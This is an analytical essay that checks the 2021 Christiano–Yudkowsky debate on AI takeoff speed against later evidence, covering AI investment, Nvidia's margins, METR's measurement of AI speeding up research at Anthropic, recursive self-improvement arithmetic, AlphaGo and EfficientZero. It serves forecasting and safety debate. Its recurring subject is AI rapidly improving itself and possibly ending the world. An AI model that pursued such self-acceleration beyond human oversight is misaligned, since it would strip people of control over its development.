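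Yudkowsky asked for something earlier to bet on, and in particular what Christiano's view ruled out before the trillions of dollars arrived, but Christiano had nothing to suggest. He predicted that AI would gradually become more valuable in many industries and that investment would grow quickly, and he could not tell what Yudkowsky's model ruled out.

Yudkowsky then weakened his side of the disagreement in a note at the end of that night's conversation. He conceded that a trillion dollars might go into what looked like AI R&D, and that the system that ended the world might still be a strange prototype off to one side, like the Wright Flyer. Trillions in spending would therefore count against his expectations about the economy but would not refute his account of how the world ends.

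Christiano's view was somewhat easier to test against economic data. He later said that if a fast takeoff did happen, the most likely way was for AI research never to grow beyond about 1% of the economy beforehand. By that reasoning, the size of the industry when AI begins to transform the world is evidence about which man was right, though it arrives very late.

Checking the forecast against actual spending requires separating R&D from capital spending. Companies report R&D, mostly salaries and computing costs, separately from capital spending on buildings and machines. As the machines wear out, companies charge part of their cost to R&D, so adding the two totals counts some money twice. Christiano's trillions included building new clusters, which is capital spending, but his $100 billion and $1 trillion figures referred to R&D.

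Google's parent company, Alphabet, reported R&D spending of $31.6 billion in 2021 and $49.3 billion in 2024, a rise of 56%. Those sums cover phones and search as well as AI. Its capital spending rose from $24.6 billion to $52.5 billion over the same period and passed $90 billion in 2025. Even combined, Alphabet's R&D and capital spending fall short of the hundreds of billions that Christiano imagined Google spending on automated AI research alone. The large technology companies' combined capital spending has reached hundreds of billions of dollars a year, much of it for AI, while their R&D spending has grown more slowly.

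The evidence modestly favours Christiano. Spending has moved far in the direction he expected but has not reached the level he described. Much of it has come in hope of future profit, as he predicted, since OpenAI and Anthropic both still spent more than they earned in 2025. Yudkowsky doubted that investors would behave this way across the economy, but he gave no probability for investment in the hundreds of billions.

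The jump that would have changed Christiano's mind has not happened, and in its literal form it is probably no longer possible. If AI R&D was $10 billion in 2021 and grew by only 50% a year, the total for 2021 to 2026 would be about $208 billion. The industry would have passed $100 billion "ever" in 2025, with no trillion-dollar year near. A sudden tenfold rise from today's larger base would still raise the same worry.

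### Ten-trillion-dollar models and ten-million-dollar programmers

In February 2022, in the comments under *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Yudkowsky recalled two more things he had called more likely under Christiano's view than under his own. One was somebody spending $10 trillion to train a single AI model. The other was programmers at about the level of Mike Blume, whom he knew of, earning an average of $10 million a year.

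Both examples are extreme versions of a gradual takeoff. Someone would spend $10 trillion on one model, roughly a tenth of world output in 2021, only if AI had become enormously profitable while people were still alive to pay for it. Programmers could earn $10 million a year only if AI made their work vastly more valuable without replacing them. If the world ends while the AI industry is still fairly small, neither has time to happen.

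Christiano accepted neither as his own prediction. He did not know what kind of programmer Blume was, but he never expected many programmers to earn over $10 million. He thought a $10 trillion training run would come only after people had faced the risk from misaligned AI. He also assumed Yudkowsky expected society to eventually spend far more than that on a single model, in which case they disagreed only about the order of events.

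Christiano suggested softer versions instead, and guessed that he considered $1 billion training runs much more likely than Yudkowsky did. Such a result would not overturn anyone's worldview, but he wrote that worldviews are more often "modestly undermined" than falsified. The offer was sensible because a $1 billion run, unlike a $10 trillion one, could happen within a few years. Yudkowsky did not give a probability.

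Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in 2024 that some models then in training cost close to $1 billion. If Christiano had given that outcome 80% and Yudkowsky 40%, it would have favoured Christiano by a factor of two. Nobody has come near $10 trillion. Press reports in 2025 described Meta offering a few AI researchers packages worth well over $10 million, but these offers are weak evidence of what ordinary good programmers earn.

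### Nvidia's lead

The only forecast about shares came out of an argument about chips. Yudkowsky had suggested that a company could still leap ahead in a smoothly growing field. His example was Google's TPUs, chips designed for machine learning, which he thought were a significant jump over the graphics chips (GPUs) that Nvidia sells. Christiano thought TPUs were about as good as GPUs and probably a bit worse. He said Nvidia's lead over its competitors let it sell GPUs at ten times what they cost.

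Yudkowsky asked how Nvidia kept up such a high markup, which struck him as "a pretty un-Paul-ish state of affairs". Christiano's view of competitive markets implied that rivals should have entered quickly. Christiano answered that the lead had not been worth much until recently, because Nvidia had sold few GPUs for anything except games. He expected the lead to shrink now that more money was at stake, and pointed to how quickly Google had caught up.

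He expected the cost of computing to fall as Nvidia's markup eroded, though manufacturers might take back some of the savings by charging more for the silicon. He also expected an eventual move away from GPUs. He thought Nvidia's shares might do all right in a general AI boom but would fall relative to those of other companies exposed to AI. He admitted that he had wrongly expected Google to compete harder for Nvidia's customers. He had moved most of his Nvidia holding into other semiconductor companies, which rose 50% over the previous year while Nvidia rose 70%. Nvidia's larger gain made him like the bet more for the year ahead.

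Yudkowsky had no competing forecast. He said readers should be impressed if Christiano beat the market, but Christiano would have to name the other companies in advance. Christiano proposed comparing Nvidia with TSMC. Both men saw problems with the pair: a comparison of just two stocks is noisy, a Chinese invasion of Taiwan could ruin TSMC for reasons unrelated to AI, and Christiano did not think TSMC was especially exposed to AI. Yudkowsky also asked over what period the markup was supposed to fall, but they never agreed on one.

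The winner would have depended on the bet's time period, which was not specified. In 2022, Nvidia's shares fell by about 50% and TSMC's American-listed shares by about 38%, so Christiano would have won a bet covering that year. By the end of 2025, however, Nvidia's shares were worth more than six times their price at the end of 2021, compared with about two and a half times for TSMC's.

The markup followed a similar course. Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of its products, was 65% in the financial year that ended in January 2022. It fell to 57% the next year and rose to 75% in the year that ended in January 2025. If *m* is the margin, the price is 1/(1 − *m*) times the direct cost, so Nvidia's average price went from about 2.9 times cost to 2.3 times and then to 4 times. These averages include gaming chips, so they can't be used to test Christiano's figure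 of ten for GPUs used in AI, but they do show that the decline he expected lasted about a year and then reversed. He set no deadline for his forecast of an eventual move away from GPUs, and Anthropic's 2025 agreement to use up to a million TPUs suggests that part of the forecast could still come true.

Christiano therefore did badly against the market over any horizon long enough for the AI boom to matter. Suppose he had given a 70% chance that Nvidia would trail TSMC over the four years. An investor who thought the two equally likely to come out ahead would have given Nvidia's lead a 50% chance, compared with Christiano's 30%, so the result would favour the investor by a factor of about 1.7. How much it favours Yudkowsky over Christiano is unknown, because Yudkowsky gave no probability. If he would also have said 70%, it favours neither of them. When Christiano made the forecast, he told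 Yudkowsky that he was welcome to predict the opposite, but that if he did not, he could not say afterwards that reality had proved him right.

The day after the chat, Yudkowsky noted that TSMC held an advantage its rivals lacked, as Intel had before it, even with competitors investing billions. He might fairly claim Nvidia's margins as another example of a lasting lead. But Christiano's case for a gradual takeoff doesn't depend on every supplier's profit margin shrinking. It depends on several developers being able to build AI of similar power at about the same time, which they can do even if they all overpay Nvidia for chips.

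## AI that speeds up AI research

Christiano's forecasts about income and investment were indirect evidence for a prediction about AI research. On 14 September 2021 he told Yudkowsky that at some point an AI system would make "(humans+AI) 2x as good at further AI progress". He wanted to predict this and then work out what AI would look like before and after. The lead time in a continuous takeoff depends on when this first doubling comes and how quickly the next ones follow.

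### The crossover and the doublings after it

Christiano expected AI to be roughly as fast as human researchers when it overtook them. Suppose human researchers produce one unit of progress a year, while AI produces an eighth of a unit in the first year and doubles its contribution every year after. Total yearly progress is then 1.125, 1.25, 1.5, 2, 3 and 5 units, growing by 11%, 20%, 33%, 50% and 67%. In the fourth year AI contributes as much as the humans do, so research moves twice as fast as it would with humans alone. Progress speeds up noticeably around then but never jumps.

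Christiano asked why AI would overtake people only once it could double its abilities in ten seconds, rather than when doubling them still took a year. He compared this to predicting that human culture would be infinitely fast by the time it overtook biological evolution. He thought the more obvious prediction was that culture would take over when the two were about equally fast.

He thought that after research speed first doubled, the next doubling might take six months and the one after that three. If the times kept halving, research would reach four times its original speed after six months, eight times after nine and sixteen times after ten and a half. The infinite series adds up to a year (6 + 3 + 1.5 + … = 12 months), though some limit, such as the supply of chips, would stop the doublings earlier. The lead time is therefore about a year from the moment AI doubles the speed of research,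 or two years if the next doubling takes twelve months, as in another version he gave.

This is much shorter than the four years in his prediction about world output. For both to hold, the economy's four-year doubling must start well before research reaches its final, fastest stage. Christiano thought AI might replace researchers, with doublings of a year each until AI took over and no earlier effect on the physical economy. He called this the most extreme fast takeoff he found plausible, but said it was unlikely. He expected people and AI to work faster together than AI alone, so the speed-up would start earlier and be more gradual.

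### Yudkowsky's objections

Yudkowsky doubted that "the rate of AI progress" meant anything measurable. "What would even be the Y-axis on that graph?" he asked. He felt that something had moved faster in 2015–2017 than in 2018–2020, but admitted he couldn't say what.

Christiano proposed measuring how quickly the computing power needed for a given task falls, or how quickly results improve when spending stays fixed. He predicted that Yudkowsky would like neither measure. Yudkowsky thought the first would be cool to know but not obviously relevant to anything important. Christiano suggested that the hard part might be combining many tasks into one measure that people care about.

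Yudkowsky also asked whether Christiano's condition would never be met if AI sped up every part of research except the journal editors. Christiano answered that he meant the gain in overall output after all the realistic delays. If a share *g* of the work stays at human speed and AI makes the rest *m* times as fast, the whole process speeds up by a factor of 1/(*g* + (1 − *g*)/*m*). If a fifth of the work stays at human speed, AI must make the rest about 2.7 times as fast to double the overall speed. If half the work stays at human speed, no finite speedup of the rest can double the overall speed.

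Christiano accepted that if human gatekeepers dominated, the doubling would never happen and he would have been wrong. He also thought a hard takeoff was very likely if people would not or could not use AI for research, for reasons unrelated to its abilities, and then one day became willing. Yudkowsky's scenario can therefore occur in Christiano's model if people leave enough of AI's ability unused.

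Yudkowsky's last objection was that the strange prototype he had in mind might never have sped up the field, because earlier versions were useless for automating research or because large companies had not adopted them. He said that AI doing *all* AI research sounded like something that would happen after the end of the world. Christiano replied that he expected AI to automate research gradually, before the world ended.

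### Two years or two hours

Cotra doubted that Christiano and Yudkowsky differed much about the technology. She recalled Yudkowsky saying that AI might go from subhuman to superhuman in two hours if this happened in the middle of a foom, or in a couple of years if it was more like scaling up AlphaGo. She pointed out that Christiano basically believed it would take a couple of years. The remaining question, which she had drawn out of them, was how much earlier the two-year foom would become possible than the two-hour foom.

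Christiano thought the time an AI would need to foom could be drawn as a smooth graph, and his natural guess was that it would halve each year. Going from two years to two hours takes about 13 halvings. At one halving a year, a system that needs two years to foom would appear about 13 years before one that needs two hours, and would finish about 11 years before the faster system appeared. For the two-hour foom to finish first, the time would have to halve every eight weeks or less on average over that range. This calculation quantifies the disagreement only for systems that can foom at all.

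Yudkowsky did not think current systems could foom, and he doubted that GPT-3 would even if it had 2³⁰ (about a billion) times longer to think than the systems of thirty years later. Christiano agreed about GPT-3, but thought the minimum ability needed was probably not very hard to reach. Cotra then suggested that both men expected the time to foom to drop from infinity to some finite number, but that Yudkowsky expected a small number and Christiano a large one. Christiano said this was probably the main disagreement. Nobody can measure the time to foom of a system that cannot yet foom, so a bet needs a substitute measure.

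### What people can now measure

Researchers have since developed several measures for the missing vertical axis. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The unit is easy to understand, but a model that can handle tasks twice as long does not necessarily make research twice as fast. The measure also becomes unreliable when models can do nearly all the tasks in the test. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported in November that the abilities of public models were also getting harder to measure.

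The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one score. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses an estimate that implies the score rises by about 15 points for every tenfold increase in training compute. An index like this can show whether models are improving faster than before, but not why.

The AI companies' own figures come closer to the cause, but they mostly describe individuals. Cunningham and colleagues list several:

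- Technical workers in a METR survey reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive.
- Anthropic reported a figure of roughly four for its Claude Mythos Preview model.
- Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.
- OpenAI said the share of its research compute that went to running coding models internally had grown a hundredfold in six months.

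Lines of code and computing budgets are not the same as research progress. By October 2026, Anthropic staff using the company's best internal model rated themselves about twelve times as productive in informal polls. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered these answers very weak evidence because people gave them with little effort and one person's productivity gain is not the same as the company's.

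METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) comes closest to measuring Christiano's quantity. METR's researchers spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed roughly fifteen employees. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, the ratio was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration.

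The doubled pace does not quite match Christiano's doubling, because AI caused only part of it. METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, or 0.72 of the 0.9 increase. Without AI's contribution, the pace would have been about 1.18 times the old one, so AI makes Anthropic's progress about 1.6 times as fast (1.9/1.18). This ignores any help AI was already giving before October 2025, so the full effect may be somewhat larger. Christiano was also referring to the whole field, while this estimate covers only one company.

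All these figures are uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and the earlier pace may have been unusually slow. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgment.

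The public data also fit either a single jump in AI progress, which would be closer to Yudkowsky's view, or a steeper trend, which would be closer to Christiano's. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi concedes that someone looking only at released models could see a single jump at Claude Mythos and otherwise no change in pace, but he argues that the unreleased models rule this out. Most of the data that could distinguish the two views are therefore inside Anthropic.

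Anthropic's safety policy sets its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration", roughly a sustained doubling of the earlier rate of progress. Cotra, who now works at METR, wrote that Anthropic seemed to her to have already crossed it, based on her own reading of the policy and METR's findings.

### Whether one doubling leads to the next

Christiano's series requires the speed-up to cause further speed-up. People often call this recursive self-improvement, but some writers use the term for any feedback, while others reserve it for full autonomy or faster-than-exponential growth, according to a research note published by METR (2026). Cunningham and colleagues instead define a *self-sustaining acceleration*, in which AI keeps speeding up its own progress even if the number of researchers and the supply of computing power stop growing.

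Their rough calculation starts with a hypothetical 1% rise in algorithmic efficiency. Efficiency doubles when developers need half the computing power to reach the same ability.

1. That adds about 0.065 points to a model's score on the Epoch index.
2. If each point makes AI research 9% more productive, research effort rises by about 0.6%.
3. They assume that efficiency eventually rises in proportion to research effort, so the original 1% produces a further gain of about 0.6%.

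The next round adds about 0.34%, and the gains shrink until the total reaches 2.4%. If a point were worth about 15%, each round would return the full 1% and the process would sustain itself. The return per round corresponds to *k* in Yudkowsky's nuclear pile, with a threshold at 1. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a point has been worth around 9% since coding agents appeared, and that its value is rising.

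The 9% comes from engineers' reports of their own productivity, so it could easily be far off. Two of the paper's authors called the calibration "very loose" in METR's note and said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

The calculation shows how Anthropic's pace could double without accelerating indefinitely. If staff and computing power keep growing at their usual rates, a return of 0.6 per round would eventually make algorithmic progress about 2.4 times as fast as it would be without feedback, and it would then stay at that multiple. A first doubling is therefore weak evidence that a second will follow in six months. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress in the next twelve months, but was not confident of this.

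The gains may also run out if AI can help with only part of the work. Suppose training a model has two steps that cost the same, and AI improves only one. Making that step ten times cheaper cuts the total cost by 45%, but making it a hundred times cheaper cuts it by only 49.5%. Cunningham and colleagues expect such temporary growth spurts. They also describe a narrow acceleration, in which AI gets much better at improving algorithms without becoming equally useful to the rest of the economy. That would fit both Christiano's forecast of a gradual speed-up in research and Yudkowsky's forecast of ordinary growth in world output.

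Events so far modestly favour Christiano on the research itself. AI has sped up Anthropic's work for months, longer than the month or hour that Yudkowsky suggested the mediocre stage would last. Yudkowsky could fairly answer that these systems are not yet improving themselves. Anthropic's researchers told METR that progress came mainly from people using AI as an assistant, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

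Another of Christiano's predictions now looks less likely to hold. In September 2021 he said he did not expect automated researchers to be able to do the machine-learning experiments of 2020 without human input before world output had doubled in four years, though he allowed that they could arrive at the start of the doubling. According to Cunningham and colleagues, recent models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours for an optimization problem, but do badly at complex debugging. If systems like these can soon do the 2020 experiments without human input and world output does not double in the following four years, he will have been wrong about the order.

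### A bet that could be written now

In 2021 nobody could have said what number to bet on. METR's assessment supplies one, along with a baseline and a range of error, so a bet on research speed is now possible. It should be about the next doublings, since both men can explain the first. Here is a draft:

| Term | Draft |
|---|---|
| Measure | How many times faster a company's models improve than they would without AI's help (about 1.6 at Anthropic in October 2026, by the calculation above) |
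| Evidence | Quarterly assessments by METR, including unreleased models, at each company that gives it access |
| Threshold | The figure more than doubles from one quarter to the next, starting from below 4 |
| Allowance for error | The low end of the new 95% range must be more than twice the previous central estimate |
| Date | 31 December 2028 |
| Judge | Three forecasters: each man picks one, and those two pick the third |

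The threshold comes from Christiano's series. If the speed rises smoothly from 2 to 4 in six months and then to 8 in the next three, it grows by a third in the first quarter and by half in the second. It first doubles within a single quarter after reaching 4, so doubling that quickly any earlier would mean faster growth than in his series.

Suppose Christiano gives this a 5% chance and Yudkowsky 20%, the kind of gap Christiano had asked for. If it happens, the result favours Yudkowsky by a factor of 4. If the deadline passes without it, the result favours Christiano by a factor of about 1.2. Unlike the bets on world growth, this one could pay Yudkowsky before the world ends, as long as that is at least one quarter away.

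METR should supply the figures but not judge the bet, because it began as a team inside Christiano's Alignment Research Center and now employs Cotra. Getting a precise quarterly figure would be harder than finding another judge. METR's estimate uses models released over about a year, so a quarterly figure would either be much noisier or average out the sudden jump it was meant to detect. Companies would also have to let METR publish the number every quarter.

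Yudkowsky might still decline the bet because it covers only the companies METR can inspect, and someone else might build his prototype. He might therefore think a jump at those companies is no more likely than Christiano does.

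## AlphaGo, EfficientZero and forecasts for single tasks

Research speed was hard to measure in 2021, but game-playing programs already had ratings and many narrower tasks had standard tests. Christiano and Yudkowsky could also discuss past results without setting the deadline that a bet on future results would need. They therefore argued at length about whether these results had broken earlier trends, and whether either of them should have expected it.

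### How far AlphaGo was ahead of the trend

DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, the following March. In a passage quoted in Issawiki's *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff*, Yudkowsky argues that AlphaGo broke the trend in Go even though it added very little innovation to existing AI technology.

Christiano measured the break using Elo ratings, which turn game results into a scale of playing strength. A player rated *D* Elo points above an opponent is expected to score 1/(1 + 10^(−*D*/400)) of the available points, which is 76% for a rating lead of 200 and 91% for a lead of 400.

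On 21 September Christiano estimated that Go programs had previously gained about 200 Elo a year. He put AlphaZero about 3,200 Elo above the programs of 2012. At the old rate that gain would have taken 16 years, but it took about five, so Go was about 11 years ahead of the earlier trend. The paper he cited describes AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go without studying human games. The table repeats his calculation for two earlier versions, using DeepMind's published ratings and the 2012 level that his figures imply.

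| System | Lead over 2012 programs | Progress at the old rate | Ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, October 2015 | 1,160 Elo | 5.8 years | 2–3 years |
| AlphaGo, March 2016 | 1,750 Elo | 8.8 years | About 5 years |
| AlphaGo Zero, October 2017 | 3,200 Elo | 16 years | About 11 years |

Christiano took off at least two years because the newer system had better hardware to play on. He also thought ratings from games between versions of the same program exaggerate differences at the top. A lead of 3,200 implies the weaker program would score about one point in 100 million games, so nobody can measure the lead directly and it has to be calculated by adding up smaller gaps. These corrections suggested seven to nine years, but his final guess was ten. At the start of the day he had guessed five or six years, so the arithmetic moved him towards Yudkowsky's position.

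Christiano still attributed the jump to the lack of earlier investment in Go programs. He said that to predict AlphaGo Zero, he would have needed to know how Elo depends on spending as a field moves from a single programmer to a large team.

That relationship determines how much of the lead his explanation can account for. Ten years of progress at the old rate is 2,000 Elo. A hundredfold increase in effort explains the whole lead if each doubling of effort adds 300 Elo, but only a third of it if each doubling adds 100. The explanation is plausible, but neither man estimated the gain per doubling, so they never tested it.

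Christiano first measured progress in "stones", the unit of handicap in Go. Yudkowsky objected, asking what the history of chess programs would look like in pawn handicaps. He worried that somebody had searched the past for a measure that made AlphaGo look predictable. Christiano answered that by a stone he meant about 230 Elo, and that his graph of earlier progress dated from 2014, before AlphaGo existed. This is a good reply to the charge of choosing the measure in hindsight.

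Yudkowsky could not remember the AI field announcing, a year before AlphaGo, that AI would beat strong professional Go players and then the world champion. He asked whether Christiano was on record predicting it. Christiano thought a paper on neural networks for Go had made AlphaGo "quite easy to see coming", and said he would look through his old comments on the forum LessWrong. He produced no such forecast in that conversation.

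### Who should have been surprised

The argument continued in public after MIRI released the logs. Yudkowsky had not predicted AlphaGo either, and had lost money betting against it. He wrote that "reality held a more extreme position than I did" on the spectrum between himself and Hanson, who had argued the gradualist side in their 2008 debate.

The two sides also disagreed about what forecasters had expected. Yudkowsky recalled that superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, gave AlphaGo about a 20% chance of beating Lee, and he had deferred to them. A commenter pointed to two public forecasting sites, Good Judgment Open and Metaculus, where the combined forecasts were at about 65% shortly before the match. Yudkowsky replied that anyone could forecast on those sites and that he had meant superforecasters. Another commenter thought it mattered little whether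 the surprise came with the Lee match or AlphaGo's earlier defeat of Fan Hui.

Christiano was still frustrated that Yudkowsky cited AlphaGo against him without offering a prediction to bet on. One commenter counted eight examples of sudden progress in Yudkowsky's argument, including humans compared with chimpanzees, nuclear weapons, AlphaFold 2 and GPT-3. Christiano had explicitly disputed three of them: AlphaGo, Google's TPU chips and the transformer, the neural network design behind GPT-3.

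AlphaGo is evidence that AI can jump years ahead of a trend, and Christiano accepted that it was ten years ahead. But it is weak evidence against his takeoff forecast, because he expected such jumps in neglected fields. Yudkowsky can't claim it as a successful prediction either, because he bet against it.

### The survey of historical jumps

Christiano thought AlphaGo was an exception and asked Yudkowsky to name technologies, other than nuclear weapons, that had changed the world as abruptly as Yudkowsky expected AI to. The most systematic evidence came from AI Impacts' survey of discontinuities. Its researchers collected suggestions of sudden technological advances and found data on related measures, such as ship size and the speed of crossing the Atlantic. They then fitted a trend to the earlier data and calculated how many years of progress at the previous rate each advance represented.

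They examined 38 trends. Ten events produced a well-supported jump of more than 100 years' progress in at least one measure, and 53 others produced smaller or less certain jumps. The ten included the first nuclear weapons, the first transatlantic telegraph cable, the steamship *Great Eastern* and a superconductor that worked at much higher temperatures than earlier ones. On average, a trend had about one large jump per thousand years. At that rate, any one trend has about a 1% chance of such a jump in a decade.

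The researchers looked for trends likely to contain jumps, so jumps are probably rarer in technology in general than in their sample, which strengthens Christiano's argument. But the results depend heavily on what they measured. Nuclear weapons were a jump of thousands of years' worth of progress in explosive power per kilogram, though AI Impacts found no clear jump in explosive power per dollar. Yudkowsky made the same point in the chats when he said somebody could surely draw a graph on which atomic bombs looked like business as usual.

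By this standard AlphaGo was not a large jump. Even AlphaGo Zero only just reaches the ten years of progress that AI Impacts required for a smaller jump, and DeepMind built up its lead over several versions. Progress in chess was smoother still. Yudkowsky guessed, without a strong opinion, that the ratings of chess programs would jump a bit for Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, and again for DeepMind's programs. Christiano replied with a Swedish list of chess programs' yearly ratings. AI Impacts had found no ten-year jump in that list between 1984 and 2018, and the largest jump was worth about four years of progress. The list leaves out Deep Blue, which ran on special hardware, and stops too early to show the full effect of neural networks.

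Yudkowsky rejected the whole comparison. He imagined somebody at the dawn of humanity measuring how high various species could fly and using the variation to estimate the chance that one would leave the atmosphere. Shulman had argued earlier, in reply to Bensinger, that the comparison covers fields with thousands or millions of contributors, including past computer science, and that ideas in those fields have not come in lumps big enough to make overall progress jumpy. The survey supports a low starting probability for a large jump in any one measure, but it can't show which measure matters for takeoff.

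### EfficientZero

On 3 November 2021 Yudkowsky brought up a new result he thought might be "straight-up falsifying Paul's view as applied to modern-day AI". EfficientZero, a system from a mostly academic team, had learned Atari video games from about two hours of play each. It built on DeepMind's MuZero, which learns to predict how a game will respond and then searches ahead for good moves. MuZero had trained on 200 million frames of play and EfficientZero on a reported 100,000, so it seemed that the new system might need as little as 1/2,000 of the data. Yudkowsky considered this line of research central to the pursuit of AGI, and DeepMind had put substantial effort into it.

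The real improvement was far smaller. Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, noted that EfficientZero's typical scores were 2.7 to 2.8 times the previous best. Yudkowsky rightly said that a ratio of scores does not measure efficiency, and wanted to know how much more play the older system would need to catch up. The writer Gwern Branwen extended a line on a graph in the paper and estimated about four times as much. Yudkowsky wrote to the paper's first author, who said the team had not measured this systematically.

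Christiano thought a fourfold gain was close to normal for this test. He roughly guessed that the best systems had improved fourfold, then twofold and now fourfold in successive years. He noted that MuZero had never held the record for learning from so little play. A small academic group had set that record in 2020 with SPR, a system that predicted games in more detail than MuZero but did not search ahead. EfficientZero combined better prediction with search, and Christiano thought that simply joining SPR and MuZero would have beaten the record comfortably.

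He said the result would have surprised him more if DeepMind had spent as much effort in 2020 on learning quickly from little play and had failed. In that case, he might have given a new project of similar size only a 10–20% chance of making big progress. Beth Barnes, another researcher, asked a friend at DeepMind, who said the company had tried the key technique before it was focused on data efficiency, found that it did not help, and then ignored it for a while. DeepMind published a paper with a very similar method that same week.

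Yudkowsky's best argument was that if the result did not count because few people had worked on the problem, then AGI could also come from research that few people had pursued since a prototype two years earlier. He asked whether Christiano's view depended on AGI coming from the mainstream, and Christiano agreed that it did. Christiano expected more work to have gone into anything that led to transformative AI than had gone into the language models of 2021. He said he would be surprised if the Atari paper became crucial to making robots work.

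In October, Yudkowsky had shared a graph of AI results that he considered "an iota of evidence" for Christiano's view. He now argued that if unprofitable Atari research could not count against that view, the graph should not count for it, since most of its results were not very profitable either. Christiano replied that most things people work on a lot improve gradually, whether or not they make money. That is a fair reply, but it means he could dismiss a large jump in Atari only because few people were working on it, not because it was worth no money.

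They then discussed an analogy to human evolution. Yudkowsky argued that someone investing in fast animals a million years ago would have improved cheetahs' muscles and tendons and ignored early humans, who would not travel faster than a cheetah until they could build machines. In the same way, companies might keep improving profitable robots while the research that leads to AGI attracts little money. Christiano answered that the important moment comes when AI can help *design* robots and other AI, and that nothing in the cheetah example corresponds to this. He expected even a mediocre version of AGI to be spectacularly valuable for research, so money would arrive years before the end.

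Holden Karnofsky, who helped run Open Philanthropy, then asked why the argument had continued after the estimate fell to fourfold. Yudkowsky conceded that he had first imagined a tenfold or hundredfold gain, and that fourfold over two years was ordinary progress in software. He also said he mainly expected some new technique to let AI do something that had not been realistically possible at all, even if it took a lot of computing power, rather than to make a particular number jump.

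On 26 November Christiano listed three ways in which events had gone as he expected: the gain was much smaller than Yudkowsky had first thought, DeepMind had a similar result of its own, and DeepMind had not cared much about this test. Yudkowsky replied, "you win a Bayes point". He added that even if his own view was right, progress would look smooth most of the time, so Christiano would win a little credit in most weeks and Yudkowsky would win back more once every year or two.

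Suppose, using invented numbers, that Christiano gives a 1% chance of a striking jump in any month and Yudkowsky gives 4%. A quiet month favours Christiano by a factor of 0.99/0.96, or about 1.03, while a jump favours Yudkowsky by a factor of 4, so it takes about 45 quiet months to cancel one jump. Anybody who counts only the striking results will therefore overrate Yudkowsky. A single quiet year provides very little evidence.

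Events have since favoured Christiano on the larger question. The most capable general systems came from language models, which received enormous investment, rather than from work on learning Atari games quickly. Yudkowsky's choice of the field most relevant to AGI now looks mistaken, but his argument that some other neglected method might matter later does not depend on Atari.

### Whether GPT systems would need a new architecture

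Yudkowsky thought reaching AGI would take at least one more big insight, and perhaps two to four, not just a larger GPT-3. Christiano did not think GPT-3 lacked a "core of generality". He expected such models to improve smoothly to human level with more layers and perhaps a different training objective.

On 21 September Yudkowsky suggested that evidence could come before takeoff if GPT-type systems stopped improving and needed "any architectural innovation" to get much further. This would support his belief that human minds differ from those of our ape ancestors in more than size. Christiano thought "any" was a silly bar, because OpenAI had already made small changes between GPT-2 and GPT-3. Yudkowsky counted the transformer as an architectural innovation, but not those changes.

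He would not explain how he distinguished qualitatively new innovations from more of the same. He said he did not want the event to occur and would rather not give other people a sense of which innovations were which. That reason makes sense for somebody who thinks such an innovation could kill everyone, but two people can't settle a bet by a rule that only one of them knows.

Two hours later he partly relented and offered to rate any five innovations that Christiano named:

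- **Looking up stored text in place of the transformer's usual attention mechanism:** a small change if the model could use three times as much text at once, but a game-changer at 100 times.
- **Layers that solve optimization problems inside the network:** a big change.
- **Reusing the network's internal state from one passage to the next, with the same weights in every layer:** not large compared with Transformer-XL, an existing design that he did consider a large change.
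- **Random internal actions trained by reinforcement, which rewards choices that lead to good results:** apparently large, though he was unsure he had understood the idea.
- **Mixture of experts, in which each input uses only part of the network:** tempting to call small, though in one sense quite a large departure.

Christiano observed that by these ratings the field was making more than one big change a year. Both men would then expect GPT-5 to contain one, so finding one would not favour either side. He suggested asking how much the changes helped. Future models might stay near the trend for transformers, with new ideas helping as much as perhaps 10 to 100 times more computing power would, or they might do radically better.

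Yudkowsky found this hard to bet on as well. He said thousands of researchers would try ideas he could not foresee, and the winner would be whichever worked better than expected. He admitted he would not have picked out the transformer from a description. He still thought that for GPT-5 to "start-to-awaken", it would need a change that altered what it could do more than the whole step from GPT-1 to GPT-3 had. By then he was running out of energy, and they stopped.

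Developers' work since then does not settle the matter. Published designs for large language models are still mostly transformers, many with mixtures of experts. GPT-3 could read about 2,000 tokens, or pieces of words, at a time. By 2024 Google offered a model that could read a million, about 500 times as many. That exceeds the 100-fold increase Yudkowsky called a game-changer, but he was rating a particular method of extending context and did not expect that method to overcome the limits he had in mind.

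Reasoning models are a harder case. Since OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, developers have used reinforcement learning to train models to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. When the Chinese company DeepSeek did this with an existing model, without changing its architecture, the model's score on a difficult mathematics contest rose from 15.6% to 71%. Christiano could argue that this was more layers and a different objective, as he had predicted, while Yudkowsky could argue that it took a new idea, similar to the random actions he had thought sounded like a large change. OpenAI stopped publishing its architectures with GPT-4, so outsiders can't check whether its later models contain a change that Yudkowsky would count in his favor.

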